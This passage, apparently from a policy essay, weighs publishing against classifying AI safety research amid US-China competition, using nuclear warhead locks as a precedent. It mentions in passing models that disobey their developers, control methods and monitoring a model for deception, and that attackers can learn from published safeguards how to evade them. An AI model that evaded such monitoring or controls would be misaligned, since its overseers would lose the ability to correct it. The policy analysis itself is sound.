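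Publishing safety methods helps only if rivals use them. Amodei said in early 2025 that DeepSeek's model was worse at withholding information about biological weapons than any other model Anthropic had tested. Xataka quoted him, in Spanish, as saying it had "absolutely no" blocks against providing that information. American labs had by then spent years publishing methods for training models to refuse such requests. Amodei is a competitor, but testers for other organisations have also found Chinese models' safeguards weak.

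This evidence concerns misuse by customers, which a developer may be willing to ignore. A model that disobeys its own developer is a problem for any company or government, including the Chinese government. Rivals therefore have a much stronger reason to adopt methods for controlling a model than methods for making it refuse harmful requests.

People who favour secrecy reply that some safety methods also make models more capable. Training on human feedback is the standard example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as safety work, to teach a model goals that people find hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, and other labs adopted it widely.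 If the US government had classified the method in 2021, it would have withheld a commercial advantage as well as a safety method.

A safety method can also help a rival without making its model more capable. A general may not deploy an AI system he doesn't trust, and a reliable way to control it would let him do so. Publishing some safety research could also help terrorists and other attackers. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain much of what a terrorist would want to know, and attackers can learn from a full description of a safeguard what they need to evade.

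These objections justify withholding particular results, but not the whole field. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separated openness about safety techniques from openness about source code, scientific methods and capabilities. He thought openness about safety was plausibly good in the short and long term. But he thought openness about code and science could make the race so close, just as advanced AI arrived, that nobody could win it while using a safety method that slowed development or reduced performance. His distinction works well for accident reports and methods of monitoring a model, but badly for training on human feedback, which is both a safety technique and a way to make models more capable.

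### The precedent of warhead locks

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating until somebody enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had them too, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. But sharing the details might reveal how American warheads worked or how to defeat their locks.

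The government shared the idea of the locks but kept the engineering secret. In December 1962, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of them. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed.

Three decades later the United States made the opposite choice when China asked for help developing such locks. The Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about weapon design. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared several of these cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), argues that complex technologies are harder to share. A country can share a simple device by describing it, but a complex one requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which exposes more secrets and takes more trust.

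A lab can explain in a few pages a safety method such as using one AI model to monitor another for signs of deception, and a competent rival can build its own version. Showing the rival how to make the method work on a particular model might require access to that model's weights or training data. The lock precedent supports publishing the explanation and withholding the weights and data.

*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that safety research could also make an agreement last longer. In its example, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 19 if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, because each has more to lose by breaking the agreement.

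Selective release would have to be fast. Under classification, an official would need to approve each safety paper, and officials who release a secret by mistake face worse consequences than those who withhold a useful result. Google DeepMind voluntarily embargoed strategic papers for six months. A safety method held back that long would reach a typical Chinese lab at about the time the lab trained the model that needed it.
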